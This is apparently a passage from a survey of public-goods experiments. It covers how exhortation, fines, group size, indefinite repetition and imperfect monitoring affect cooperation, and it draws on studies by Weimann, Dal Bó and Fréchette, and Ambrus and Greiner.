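Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2017), in *On the long-run efficacy of punishments and recommendations*, tested how long a message from the experimenter, without promises from the players, could sustain cooperation. Students in Auckland played in groups of four with an MPCR of 0.5. After ten ordinary rounds, the experimenter gave some groups a written message and read it aloud. The experimenter told them, "You should contribute 10 tokens in each round", which was their whole endowment, and explained that everyone would double their money if they all did so. In other groups, players could fine each other instead.

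In the longer of two experiments, 232 students played 20 more rounds, and the experimenter repeated the message every fourth round. Some groups expected to finish after 12 of these rounds and then received a surprise invitation to play 8 more.

| Groups | Intervention | Round 11 | Round 30 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers | Message | 91% | 56% | 73% |
| Strangers | Message and surprise restart | 92% | 72% | 83% |
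| Strangers | Fines | 63% | 70% | 68% |
| Partners | Message | 97% | 62% | 82% |
| Partners | Message and surprise restart | 91% | 70% | 90% |
| Partners | Fines | 64% | 75% | 80% |

*Earnings as a share of the maximum. Players earn 50 percent if nobody contributes.*

The message helped immediately, but its effect faded. Fines reduced earnings at first and raised them later. Players earn half the maximum without contributing anything, so by round 30 strangers who heard the message were getting only about an eighth of the possible gain from cooperation. Some of that drop is the usual decline near the end of a game, since players knew which round was the last. The groups with a restart did best on average, but Andreoni's players also contributed more after a restart, even though they had heard no message. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit did not test whether a restart would have helped the groups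 with fines.

The effect of exhortation also seems to fade faster than that of promises made in person. In the shorter Auckland experiment, partners heard the message before each of ten rounds, and their share of the possible gain fell from 90 to 36 percent. At Brown, after one five-minute conversation, the share fell from 100 to 78 percent over ten rounds, even though contributing paid less there. The comparison is rough because the participants and procedures differed. Students may also have taken the message as an instruction from the experimenter, and a message from a rival would lack that authority.

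### Unequal players, outsiders and hidden cheating

The players at Brown had equal endowments and the same information, and the experimenters did not let them make threats or side payments. Real negotiators may work under none of these conditions but may face other constraints, such as antitrust restrictions on what competing companies can agree to.

Inequality makes promises harder to negotiate, because players who want the same total may disagree about who should hold back. Even so, Ostrom reports that groups who could talk came close to the best total when Hackett, Schlager and Walker gave four players in a commons 24 tokens each and the other four 8. When the experimenters assigned the larger endowments at random, two-thirds of all investments were exactly 8 tokens, so some players with 24 must have limited themselves to the most that a player with 8 could invest. Investments varied more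 when players had bought the larger endowments at auction, perhaps because the buyers felt entitled to use more. By contrast, unequal players often failed to agree when Schmidt and Ockenfels asked them to negotiate separate commitments.

Players with private information can mislead others about what cooperation is worth as well as about what they will do. Cox and Stoddard (2018) give the example of farmers deciding whether to adopt better practices, when each knows something about the value of those practices that the others don't. A farmer who learns that a practice does less good than people believe may keep quiet if she benefits when her neighbors adopt it.

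Promises also become much weaker when some people do not take part in the conversation. Schmitt, Swope and Walker let only six of the eight players in a commons talk, and everyone still saw only the total investment. When the two outsiders could invest as much as they liked, the groups achieved 6 percent of the possible gain. Ostrom gives two figures, 62 and 73 percent, for earlier groups in which all eight could talk. Most of the loss came directly from the six insiders, who invested an average of 9.0 tokens each, twice the best level. The outsiders invested an average of 9.9 each. Insiders reached an agreement in only 31 percent of cases and broke it half the time, since they could blame the outsiders for any excess.

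When Schmitt and colleagues restricted the outsiders to between 4 and 12 tokens, the groups achieved 80 percent of the possible gain. Insiders then knew roughly how much the outsiders could have added, so a large breach was harder to hide. These figures come from only three experiments of each kind, but the difference is very large.

Hidden cheating may also become harder to manage as the number of players grows. In Ostrom's 10-token groups, players broke their promises 5 percent of the time. If each player independently cheats at that rate, a group of eight will have at least one cheat in about a third of rounds, and a group of 50 in more than nine rounds out of ten. Balliet nevertheless found that communication had a stronger effect in larger groups, so talk may compensate for some of the other difficulties of size.

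## Do larger groups cooperate less?

Most of these experiments used groups of four to eight people, but many public goods depend on far more people. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interest". Nobody in a large group notices whether one person contributes, so he thought even an unselfish person had little reason to. He compared someone who contributes anyway to a man who tries to hold back a flood with a pail, whom others would consider a crank rather than a saint (quoted in Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019, *Public good provision by large groups*).

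Olson thought small groups had two advantages. One member may value the good enough to pay for it alone, and members can put social pressure on each other to do their share. The standard public-goods game has neither advantage, because the MPCR is below 1 for everyone and the players are anonymous. The game can therefore test only the part of his claim that says contributions fall when there are more players, or when each player gets less back from contributing.

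### More players or a lower return

These two changes often happen together. With a multiplier of 1.6, the MPCR is 0.4 among four players but only 0.04 among 40. Economists call this crowding, and it affects roads and fishing grounds, where each extra user leaves less for the others. But one more person can breathe clean air without leaving less for anyone else. For a good like that, the MPCR stays the same as the group grows, so each contribution produces a larger total benefit.

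| Players | MPCR if the multiplier stays at 1.6 | Multiplier if the MPCR stays at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 4 |
| 40 | 0.04 | 16 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 40 |

With crowding, each member's return from a contribution shrinks as the group grows, so a contributor loses 98 percent of each token in a group of 100, compared with 60 percent in a group of four. If the larger group contributes less, the reason may be this larger loss rather than the number of people.

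*Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) separated the effect of group size from that of the MPCR by comparing groups of 4 and 10 at MPCRs of 0.3 and 0.75. *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) added groups of 40 and 100, partly because critics had objected that ten people is still a small group. The averages below come from *Cooperation in small groups* (Nosenzo, Quercia and Sefton, 2013), which used the original data.

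| Experiment | MPCR | 4 players | 10 players | 40 players | 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac and Walker | 0.3 | 13% | 29% | – | – |
| Isaac and Walker | 0.75 | 50% | 46% | – | – |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.3 | 18% | 26% | 44% | 40% |
| Isaac and colleagues | 0.75 | 43% | 44% | 39% | 38% |

*Average contribution as a share of the endowment.*

Larger groups contributed more than smaller ones when the MPCR was fixed at 0.3, and about the same when it was fixed at 0.75. When growth lowered the MPCR, larger groups contributed less, as Olson expected. For example, four players with an MPCR of 0.75 and ten players with an MPCR of 0.3 both have a multiplier of 3, but in the earlier experiment the four contributed 50 percent and the ten contributed 29 percent. Isaac and Walker concluded that free riding increased when growth lowered the MPCR, and they found no significant effect of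 group size alone. Nosenzo and colleagues tested the same data and did find a significant difference at an MPCR of 0.3, with larger groups contributing more.

### Grade points and missed deadlines

The 1994 comparison is less clean than it looks in the table. Few laboratories could seat 100 people, and paying them was expensive, so Isaac and colleagues ran 77 of their 87 experiments over several days and rewarded students with extra credit instead of cash, worth up to 3 points on their course average. Students logged on from campus computers once a round.

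After the first round, a student who missed a deadline automatically contributed nothing. In groups of 100, between 35 and 45 percent of members missed the deadline in each of the last five rounds. In groups of four with an MPCR of 0.3, the share rose as high as 60 percent. Some of the gap between small and large groups may therefore come from missed deadlines. Missing a deadline could be a form of free riding, but the student could also have forgotten.

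The payment formula also meant that students in large groups lost fewer grade points by contributing. It converted earnings into a score from 0, for the lowest amount a student could have earned, to 1, for the highest, and then multiplied the score by 3. With an MPCR of 0.3 and 50 tokens per round, possible earnings ranged from 15 to 95 cents a round in a group of four and from 15 cents to $15.35 in a group of 100. In either group, a student earned 35 cents more per round by keeping all 50 tokens than by contributing them. Over ten rounds, that difference came to about 1.3 grade points in the group of four and 0.07 in the group of 100.

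This can't be the whole explanation for the higher contributions. The formula also greatly reduced what people in large groups lost by contributing at an MPCR of 0.75, but contributions there did not rise with group size. Three groups of 40 that played for cash in a single session, with an MPCR of 0.3, contributed even more than the extra-credit groups. But these were only three groups, and the members of the third had all played in the first two.

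Isaac and colleagues also tried an MPCR of 0.03 in groups of 40, and contributions dropped quickly. In the one group that played for cash, they fell to about 5 percent by round five and zero in round ten. This was close to Olson's prediction, but the result came from a single group whose members had played before. Testing the prediction properly required many large groups playing for cash with very low returns.

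### Linking four laboratories

Weimann and colleagues ran that test by connecting laboratories in Bonn, Duisburg-Essen, Göttingen and Magdeburg over the internet. Participants could use a silent video link to check that people in the other rooms were really taking part. They played ten rounds in fixed groups, received 120 euro cents a round and learned the group's average contribution after each one. Across two projects, 5,160 people played in groups of 8 to 100.

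Linking the laboratories apparently did not change behavior. Groups of eight spread over the four sites contributed 26.9 percent, and groups of eight in a single laboratory contributed 26.1 percent. The researchers then compared the linked groups of eight with groups of 60 and 100.

| Players | MPCR | First round | Last round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.25 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
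| 60 | 0.02 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 60 | 0.04 | 35.6% | 7.5% | 20.2% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 100 | 0.04 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

Members of the large groups started by giving between a quarter and two-fifths of their money, although each euro they gave returned them only 2 or 4 cents. Weimann and colleagues conclude that large groups can provide a public good "in the same way as small groups". But giving declined in both large and small groups. By round ten, members of the large groups gave 3 to 9 of their 120 cents, and members of the groups of eight gave 15.

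Average contributions were similar to those in groups of eight in only one of the four large-group treatments. In that treatment, groups of 100 with an MPCR of 0.04 did not differ significantly from groups of eight, but with eight groups of each size, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. Groups in the other three treatments contributed significantly less than the groups of eight. The results count against the claim that people give nothing when their own contribution hardly matters, but they do not show that a very low return has no effect on contributions.

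Increasing the group from 60 to 100 players at the same MPCR again raised average contributions slightly, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Doubling the MPCR from 0.02 to 0.04 raised them by about 9 points, even though the net cost of contributing a cent fell only from 0.98 to 0.96 cents. In a group of 100, however, the doubling raised the group's total return on each cent contributed from 2 to 4 cents. Players therefore seem to have responded to how much a contribution benefited everyone.

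### The MPCR-distance and the minimal profitable coalition

If both the MPCR and the number of players matter, a single measure that combines them might predict contributions. Weimann and colleagues propose the MPCR-distance, which is how far the MPCR lies above the lowest value at which contributing benefits the group:

d = MPCR − 1/N

With 8 players and an MPCR of 0.25, d is 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125. With 100 players and an MPCR of 0.04, d is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. Weimann and colleagues argue that a larger d makes it more obvious to players that everyone gains if everyone cooperates. They also expected each further increase in d to matter less, since players can't become much more aware of something already obvious.

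An older measure, from the economists Douglas Davis and Charles Holt, is the minimal profitable coalition. This is the smallest share of the group that must contribute everything for contributors to earn at least what they would if nobody contributed:

minimal profitable coalition = 1 ÷ (MPCR × N)

With 8 players and an MPCR of 0.25, a coalition needs four contributors to break even, or 50 percent of the group. With 100 players and an MPCR of 0.04, it needs 25 contributors, or 25 percent. A coalition that can profit on its own will not necessarily form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out that the coalition's members face their own collective-action problem, made worse by the feeling that everyone else is free riding. Players in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment had the same complaint when they rejected organizations that would have left one person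 out.

The coalition depends only on the multiplier, MPCR × N, so crowding does not change it, but d shrinks as a crowded group grows. The two measures always rank treatments the same way when groups are the same size, but they differ on whether crowding matters. Weimann and colleagues ran 13 treatments in the linked laboratories, and several had the same multiplier but different numbers of players.

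| Multiplier | Minimal profitable coalition | Players | MPCR | d | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 83% | 20 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 12.0% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 30 | 0.04 | 0.007 | 10.3% |
| 1.2 | 83% | 60 | 0.02 | 0.003 | 11.1% |
| 2 | 50% | 8 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 26.9% |
| 2 | 50% | 100 | 0.02 | 0.010 | 13.4% |
| 2.4 | 42% | 40 | 0.06 | 0.035 | 19.0% |
| 2.4 | 42% | 60 | 0.04 | 0.023 | 20.2% |
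| 3.6 | 28% | 30 | 0.12 | 0.087 | 25.6% |
| 3.6 | 28% | 60 | 0.06 | 0.043 | 26.0% |

Among groups of 20 to 60, contributions were nearly the same whenever the multiplier was the same, as the coalition measure predicts. Between groups of 8 and 100, they halved, as d predicts. The cost of contributing may explain the difference. It rose from 75 to 98 percent of each cent between 8 and 100 players, but only from 94 to 98 percent between 20 and 60. In Isaac and Walker's experiment, growth from 4 to 10 players at a constant multiplier raised the cost from 25 to 70 percent, and contributions fell sharply. Adding players at a constant multiplier may therefore reduce contributions most when groups are small. However, Weimann and colleagues did not design their treatments to test this, and each average comes from only eight groups.

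Weimann and colleagues compared the measures using regressions and a score that rewards close fit and penalizes extra variables, where lower is better. In their main example, the coalition alone scored −308, d alone scored −302, and d with its square, which lets the effect of d level off, scored −332. This last version fitted best in 8 of their 12 regressions, while the coalition fitted best in two regressions on individual first-round contributions. So d fits better than the coalition only if its effect can level off, although they had predicted that it would before running the later treatments.

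The regressions do not show that players contributed more because the benefits were more obvious, since nobody measured what players noticed. People who simply care about the group's earnings could also respond to the distance, because it equals the group's net gain from each contributed token divided by the number of members. With 100 players and an MPCR of 0.04, a token returns 4 to the group and costs 1, a net gain of 3, or 0.03 per member. Publicizing the benefits of cooperation would help if people had overlooked them, but might do little if they had already weighed them against the cost.

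### Groups of two to eight

Researchers know less about very small groups, because most experiments on group size use groups of four or more. Nosenzo and colleagues therefore included groups of two and three. In their experiment, 364 students in Nottingham played ten rounds in fixed groups and saw each member's contribution after every round.

| MPCR | Players | First round | Last round | All rounds |
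|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 40% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 8 | 52% | 2.7% | 23% |
| 0.75 | 2 | 77% | 27% | 72% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 71% | 25% | 55% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 74% | 31% | 65% |
| 0.75 | 8 | 77% | 19% | 49% |

At the low MPCR, larger groups again contributed more. At the high MPCR, contributions started near three-quarters in all the groups but fell faster in larger ones. The clearest difference was between groups of two and groups of eight. Contributions did not fall steadily with each added player, since groups of three contributed less than groups of four, though not significantly. Nosenzo and colleagues suggest that because a contribution benefits more people in a larger group, group size can raise low contributions but has little room to raise high ones, so the difficulty of sustaining cooperation in a larger group becomes more visible. Experiments with competing sellers also find less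 cooperation as the number of sellers grows.

One explanation is that a single free rider, or "bad apple", can ruin cooperation and that larger groups are more likely to contain one. If 23 percent of people free ride, as in Fischbacher and Gächter's sample, 59 percent of pairs will have no free rider, compared with 35 percent of groups of four and 12 percent of groups of eight. But one free rider has less influence in a larger group. If everyone else contributes equally, one free rider lowers the average contribution each contributor sees from the others by a third in a group of four and by a seventh in a group of eight. Players who match the average would therefore cut back more slowly in the larger group. The bad-apple explanation works best if people stop contributing as soon as they see anyone free ride.

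Nosenzo and colleagues also mention a simpler possibility, that people in small groups expect their choices to affect what others do next. In a pair, each player has only the other's contribution to respond to. This fits the results for pairs, whose contributions stayed fairly stable until round nine and then dropped to 27 percent in round ten, the last round, when they could no longer influence what the other player did next.

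Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, found that contributions started at similar levels in groups of all sizes but declined more slowly in larger ones. They recruited 1,110 people from the general population to play online in groups of 10, 40 and 100, with an MPCR of 0.3. A tenfold increase in group size raised efficiency by 10 percent. In Nottingham, by contrast, contributions in the larger low-return groups started higher than in smaller ones and declined about as fast. The online experiment ran over several days and counted missed rounds as zero, so differences in procedure may explain part of the conflict.

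Participants in the online experiment kept expecting more free riding in larger groups, but the share of free riders did not change with group size, and contributors gave more in larger groups. Olson's claim may therefore describe what many people believe about large groups better than how they behave in the laboratory.

### Visibility, bargaining and enforcement

A meta-analysis of 27 experiments by Jennifer Zelmer, cited by Nosenzo and colleagues, found that group size had a positive but only marginally significant effect on cooperation. So in the standard game, adding players does little harm to cooperation unless it lowers each player's return or the group was already very small and cooperative. Outside the laboratory, adding members usually also changes what they can see, negotiate and enforce.

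Free riding is harder to notice in larger groups when members see only the average contribution. In the linked laboratories, a player who cut their contribution from 120 cents to nothing lowered the average by 15 cents in a group of eight and by 1.2 cents in a group of 100. Players in the smaller groups could do little with this clearer information, because they could not identify the free rider, complain or refuse to deal with that person again. Weimann and colleagues accept that members of real small groups can do these things, and that the standard game represents Olson's large groups better than his small ones. Their results are therefore compatible with his view that small groups cooperate better when members know each other.

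Bargaining becomes harder as the number of parties grows, even if the payoffs stay the same. Four parties who negotiate in pairs have six sets of terms to settle, while twelve parties have 66. The larger groups in Detemple and Kosfeld's study, for example, almost never formed institutions.

Peer punishment can remain effective in larger groups. *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, by Xu, Cadsby and colleagues, compared groups of 4 and 40. When the marginal per-capita return (MPCR) was held constant, punishment improved efficiency more in the groups of 40, even though 40 people have more trouble coordinating who should punish.

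Crowding would probably weaken that result, because it also lowers the return to the punisher. In Zurich's fixed groups, the average improvement after a fine earned the punisher 1.84 tokens a round. At an MPCR of 0.04, the same improvement would earn less than 0.2. A shared enforcer avoids this problem if members can split a fixed cost. Split equally, the cost of the enforcer that took 6 tokens a round would be 1.5 tokens each for four members and 0.15 each for 40. But an enforcer who has to inspect every member would cost more as the group grew, so the cost per member might not fall.

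## Does repeated play help, and what must players be able to see?

Players can also deter free riding without fines or an enforcer, by threatening to stop contributing. When everyone knows which round is the last, backward induction makes this threat ineffective. Under indefinite repetition, play continues after each round with a known probability, δ, so a free rider always risks losing the others' contributions in later rounds.

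### How likely must another round be?

Suppose the four players in the earlier game, with 20 tokens each and an MPCR of 0.4, all follow the grim trigger strategy. Each contributes everything until someone falls short, and then contributes nothing for the rest of the game. While all four contribute, each earns 32 tokens a round. A player who keeps her tokens earns 44 in that round, a gain of 12, and 20 in every later round, a loss of 12 each time. The expected number of later rounds is δ/(1 − δ), so free riding does not raise her expected earnings if that number is at least one, which requires a δ of at least 0.5.

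The same comparison works for any linear public-goods game. For each token she keeps, a free rider gains 1 − MPCR now and loses MPCR × N − 1 in each later round. She has no reason to free ride if:

δ/(1 − δ) × (MPCR × N − 1) ≥ 1 − MPCR

Solving for δ gives:

δ ≥ (1 − MPCR) / (MPCR × (N − 1))

The top of the fraction is what a player loses by contributing a token, and the bottom is what she receives when each of the others contributes one. With four players, the threshold is 0.78 at an MPCR of 0.3 and 0.11 at an MPCR of 0.75. At an MPCR of 0.3, moving from four players to ten lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.26, because a free rider then risks losing the contributions of nine others instead of three. Larger groups lose this advantage if crowding reduces the MPCR enough. If the multiplier stays at 1.6, the MPCR falls as the group grows, and the threshold rises from 0.5 with four players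 to 0.62 with 100.

The threat is credible because once the others have stopped contributing, each player does best to stop too. No response available without fines is harsher, so if this one doesn't deter a selfish player, a milder one won't either. But contributing nothing from the start is also an equilibrium at every δ, so the formula gives only the conditions under which selfish players could cooperate, and experiments are needed to find out whether people do.

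### Evidence from pairs

Most of these experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A two-player public-goods game in which players must give everything or nothing is a special case of this game. After each round, a computer randomly determines whether the pair plays another round. When a game ends, players usually start another with a new partner.

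In an early experiment, Roth and Murnighan (1978) found that first-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 percent as δ rose from 0.105 to 0.895. Their participants played just one repeated game at each δ, against a programmed opponent. Later experimenters let people play many games. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They estimated how often experienced players would cooperate under Roth and Murnighan's payoffs, which are equivalent to those in a two-player public-goods game with an MPCR of 0.75.

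| Game | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Seventh | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Fifteenth | 20% | 50% | 81% |

*Estimated first-round cooperation. The threshold for these payoffs is 0.33.*

Players respond strongly to δ, the chance that the game continues after each round, only once they have some experience. Beginners barely respond to it, though they understand the odds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó asked players how long they expected a game to last, and they guessed 1.96 rounds on average when the true average was 2, and 3.81 when it was 4. With experience, players seem to learn what cooperation is worth and how many others will try it. They were 12 percentage points more likely to start a game with a new partner by cooperating if their last partner had started that way.

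In the fifteenth game, 53 percent of players cooperated in the first round when δ was high enough for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 17 percent when it was not. Above that threshold, each 0.1 increase in δ was associated with about 10 percentage points more cooperation. About two-thirds of the choices come from papers that Dal Bó or Fréchette co-wrote, but they report that the main results hold in the other researchers' data.

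Even so, nearly half of experienced players defected in games where cooperation could have sustained itself. In the seventh game, first-round cooperation ranged from 0 to 87 percent across treatments above the threshold. These players often did not cooperate even when an equilibrium allowed it, contrary to the common assumption about rivals.

### Strategic uncertainty

Much of that variation comes from strategic uncertainty, or not knowing which strategy the others will follow. The threshold formula assumes that everyone else is using the grim trigger. A player who is unsure of this also has to consider what she loses if she cooperates and they do not.

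In the four-player game, contributing in the first round costs a player 12 tokens whatever the others do. She gets back 12 tokens in each later round only if all three others follow the trigger strategy, because a single free rider makes the rest stop contributing. Her expected earnings from the trigger strategy are at least as high as from never contributing only if the chance that all three others will cooperate, multiplied by the expected number of later rounds, is at least one.

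| δ | Expected later rounds | Chance needed that all three cooperate | Chance needed for each, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 50% | 79% |
| 0.75 | 3 | 33% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 11% | 48% |

When δ is exactly at the threshold, cooperating is worthwhile for a player only if she is certain that everyone else will cooperate. If δ is well above the threshold, she can have some doubt, but she still needs more confidence in each person than she would in a pair with the same payoffs at stake, because three others have to cooperate instead of one.

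Dal Bó and Fréchette use the same kind of calculation for pairs, and it helps explain why cooperation differed between treatments. In one game with a δ of 0.75, a player who cooperated with a defector lost so much that she needed to be 80 percent sure her partner would cooperate for it to be worth the risk, and hardly anyone cooperated. In another, with a δ of 0.875, she needed to be only 5 percent sure, and 86 percent cooperated. Cooperation became common only when it was worth the risk even for players who seriously doubted their partners.

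Promises can also make a player think the others are more likely to cooperate, even though promises do not change δ or the payoffs. They had this effect in the Amsterdam experiment by He and colleagues.

### Which strategies people use

Researchers infer strategies from sequences of choices or ask players to submit a complete plan. Three simple strategies together accounted for a majority of play in 15 of the 17 treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare: always defecting, the grim trigger, and tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

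Players therefore punish defection by withholding cooperation, as the theory requires, and their motives seem largely strategic. Reuben and Suetens had players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players cooperated less when choosing for the last round. In a study by Dreber and colleagues, generosity in a separate task did not predict cooperation when δ was high enough to support it, and most players said they were trying to earn the most points in the long run.

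Given these findings, well-advised players seem more likely to cooperate under indefinite repetition than in the basic public-goods game, where good advice probably lowers contributions. Under indefinite repetition, a selfish adviser would recommend restraint if δ was high and the other parties seemed likely to reciprocate.

Tit-for-tat is less effective in a group than in a pair, because a player who withholds tokens to punish a free rider also hurts the other contributors, who may then retaliate.

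### Groups and known end dates

An uncertain end has helped cooperation less in groups than in pairs. *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017) compared games that had a known last round with games that ended at random. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's summary, contributions were no higher when the end was random, but they fell less between the first round and the last.

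One possible reason is that groups have more to coordinate. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* points out how simple the decisions in the two-player experiments are, with each player choosing between two actions. A player with 20 tokens in a group of four has 21 possible contributions and three people to predict. Another reason may be that many people already contribute early in games with a known end, out of conditional cooperation or confusion, which leaves less room for an uncertain end to raise contributions. The threshold formula doesn't imply that groups will choose the cooperative equilibrium, so Lugovskyy and colleagues' result does not refute it. But the result does make it risky to assume that the large effects found in pairs carry over to groups.

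In games with a known end, selfish players should defect from the first round. Whether real players do depends on the game's length. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether experience made players defect earlier or later in the game. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalyzed five earlier experiments with 340 participants and ran a new one. In the reanalyzed data, average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight. First-round cooperation was close to zero in two-round games and low in four-round games, but rose with experience in games of eight or ten rounds.

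Embrey and colleagues explain this with two opposing changes. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting. With practice, they learn to cooperate as long as their partner does until a chosen round, and then defect in every remaining round. This reduces early defections, so cooperation rises at first. But a player who expects her partner to defect from round nine does better to defect from round eight, and once partners learn to expect that, they do better to defect from round seven. In every treatment, players who had learned this type of strategy first defected earlier as they gained experience.

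Players therefore learn backward induction slowly, by playing many games rather than by reasoning before the first. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and used it to simulate many more games. When the payoffs favored cooperation, a good deal of it survived in the simulations, although it kept declining slowly.

A longer game also supports more cooperation, partly because there is more to gain from establishing it. When Embrey and colleagues varied both the length and the payoffs but kept the value of trying to cooperate the same, first-round cooperation hardly changed. They found only four papers in which people played several complete public-goods games with a known end, so it is less clear how fast cooperation would unravel in larger groups.

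### Late or mistaken information

The threshold formula assumes that everyone learns about free riding before the next round. Under imperfect monitoring, players see one another's choices with error, after a delay, or only in aggregate. Each limitation weakens the threat in a different way.

If the others take d rounds to notice and respond, a free rider collects the immediate gain d times before any loss begins. The condition becomes:

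δ^d ≥ (1 − MPCR) / (MPCR × (N − 1))

In the four-player game, δ must then be at least 0.71 if the response takes two rounds and 0.84 if it takes four. Faster detection can therefore support cooperation as much as a longer relationship can.

Recording errors can set off the grim trigger even when nobody has cheated. Suppose everyone sees the same records, and each contribution has a 10 percent chance of appearing as zero. When all four players contribute, at least one record will be wrong in 34 percent of rounds, so the trigger would end cooperation after about three rounds on average. Players who know this have less to lose by cheating, so the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.76.

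Having only aggregate information does less to weaken the threat to stop contributing. Players who see an accurate total can tell that someone has fallen short and stop contributing in response, even if they don't know who it was. They need individual records only to penalize the person responsible.

Pairs adapt to errors quite well. In an experiment by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, the computer had a one-in-eight chance of reversing each choice, and players saw only the resulting choices. Many waited for two or three defections in a row before responding, or returned to cooperation after a period of punishment. Across the studies that Dal Bó and Fréchette review, these more complex strategies made up about half of play when there were errors and 15 percent when there were none. First-round cooperation was often about as high as with accurate information, though in some experiments players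 found it hard to sustain cooperation to the end.

### Fines based on wrong records

Errors do much more harm when players can fine one another. *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2011) adapted the 50-round game in which Gächter, Renner and Sefton had found that punishment eventually left players better off. In it, 339 students in Sydney played in fixed groups of three with an MPCR of 0.5, and each student gave either all 20 tokens or none. In half of the treatments, a contribution had a 10 percent chance of appearing in the public record as no contribution. A free rider's record was always correct. Players learned their true earnings only at the end, so they could not use them to check the records.

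Some groups could not fine anyone. In others, each token a punisher spent cost the target three tokens, up to what the target had earned in that round. In groups with strong fines, each token spent cost the target six, with no such limit.

| Fines | Contribution, accurate records | Contribution, 10% errors | Earnings, accurate records | Earnings, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6 | 4.0 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
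| Regular | 12.4 | 9.6 | 23.7 | 19.1 |
| Strong | 17.6 | 16.0 | 25.5 | 23.5 |

*Tokens per player per round. Players earn 20 each if nobody contributes and 30 if everyone does.*

Regular fines more than doubled contributions even with errors in the records, yet players earned less than the 20 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Earnings had levelled off by the second half of the game, so more rounds would probably not have helped. Players also earned less than those in groups without fines, but the difference is significant only in Ambrus and Greiner's regression, not in their simpler comparison of group averages (p = 0.319). The evidence that errors made regular fines less worthwhile is stronger than the evidence that groups would have been better off without fines.

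Players could not tell contributors with a false record from free riders, so they treated them much like free riders. Under regular fines with errors, a record of no contribution drew 2.2 punishment points on average, which cost the target nearly 7 tokens. A contributor had a one-in-ten chance of getting such a record in each round. Players who were fined were less likely to contribute in the next round. This was true even of those who could see that their record had been wrong, though the effect on them was smaller.

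The error rate and average contributions imply that about 8 percent of records of no contribution were false under regular fines, and nearly 30 percent under strong fines, which produced more cooperation. If everyone contributes, every such record is false. A single record of no contribution is therefore weaker evidence of cheating in a group that cooperates well, and a mistaken fine can also do the most damage there.

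In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni varied how accurately players could see each other's contributions. The players, mostly students in Bonn, played ten rounds in fixed groups of four with an MPCR of 0.4. Each player received a separate signal of what each of the others had given. A wrong signal showed a random amount, so two players could see different figures for the same person. Each token a player spent on fines took three from the target.

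| Correct signals | Fines possible | Average contribution | Share of possible gain, rounds 1–5 | Share of possible gain, rounds 6–10 | Decisions that led to a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | No | 9.2 | 55% | 37% | – |
| 50% | No | 8.8 | 54% | 34% | – |
| 100% | Yes | 16.8 | 42% | 69% | 12.8% |
| 90% | Yes | 16.4 | 48% | 44% | 17.5% |
| 50% | Yes | 11.3 | 12% | 8% | 25.2% |

*Contributions in tokens out of 20. Players made one decision about each other member in every round. The first row uses data from Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter.*

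Without fines, errors in the signals hardly affected contributions. With fines, a 10 percent error rate left contributions almost unchanged but kept earnings from growing as they did with accurate signals. At a 50 percent error rate, groups with fines did far worse than groups without them, even though they could have chosen not to fine anyone.

Players punished about twice as often when half the signals were wrong as when signals were accurate, though they made each fine slightly smaller. Grechenig and colleagues had expected players to punish less when they were unsure. The punishment counts include deserved fines as well as mistaken ones, but the risk to contributors was high. When signals were 90 percent accurate, someone who gave all 20 tokens had a 27 percent chance that at least one of the other three players would see a lower figure. At 50 percent accuracy, the chance was 88 percent.

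Each punishment point led below-average contributors to give about 0.7 tokens more in the next round and led the rest to give about 0.5 tokens less. Players did not allow for the possibility of a mistake, as these reactions did not differ significantly with the accuracy of the signals. As signals became less reliable, more punishment fell on people who responded by giving less.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that a group should require strong evidence before allowing sanctions, and that smaller fines are a poor substitute for better evidence. Ambrus and Greiner's results complicate this advice, because strong fines raised contributions enough to offset the damage from errors. But earnings were only about the same as without fines, and a real organization might not survive a heavy penalty it did not deserve.

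Letting groups rather than individuals decide whether to punish may help more. *Democratic Punishment in Public Good Games with Perfect and Imperfect Observability* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2015) reports a later experiment in which groups decided by majority vote whether to punish a member. Cooperation and earnings were higher than with individual punishment, whether or not the records contained errors. A vote cannot correct a false record that everyone sees, and Ambrus and Greiner attribute the gain mainly to less antisocial punishment.

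### When one player may soon win

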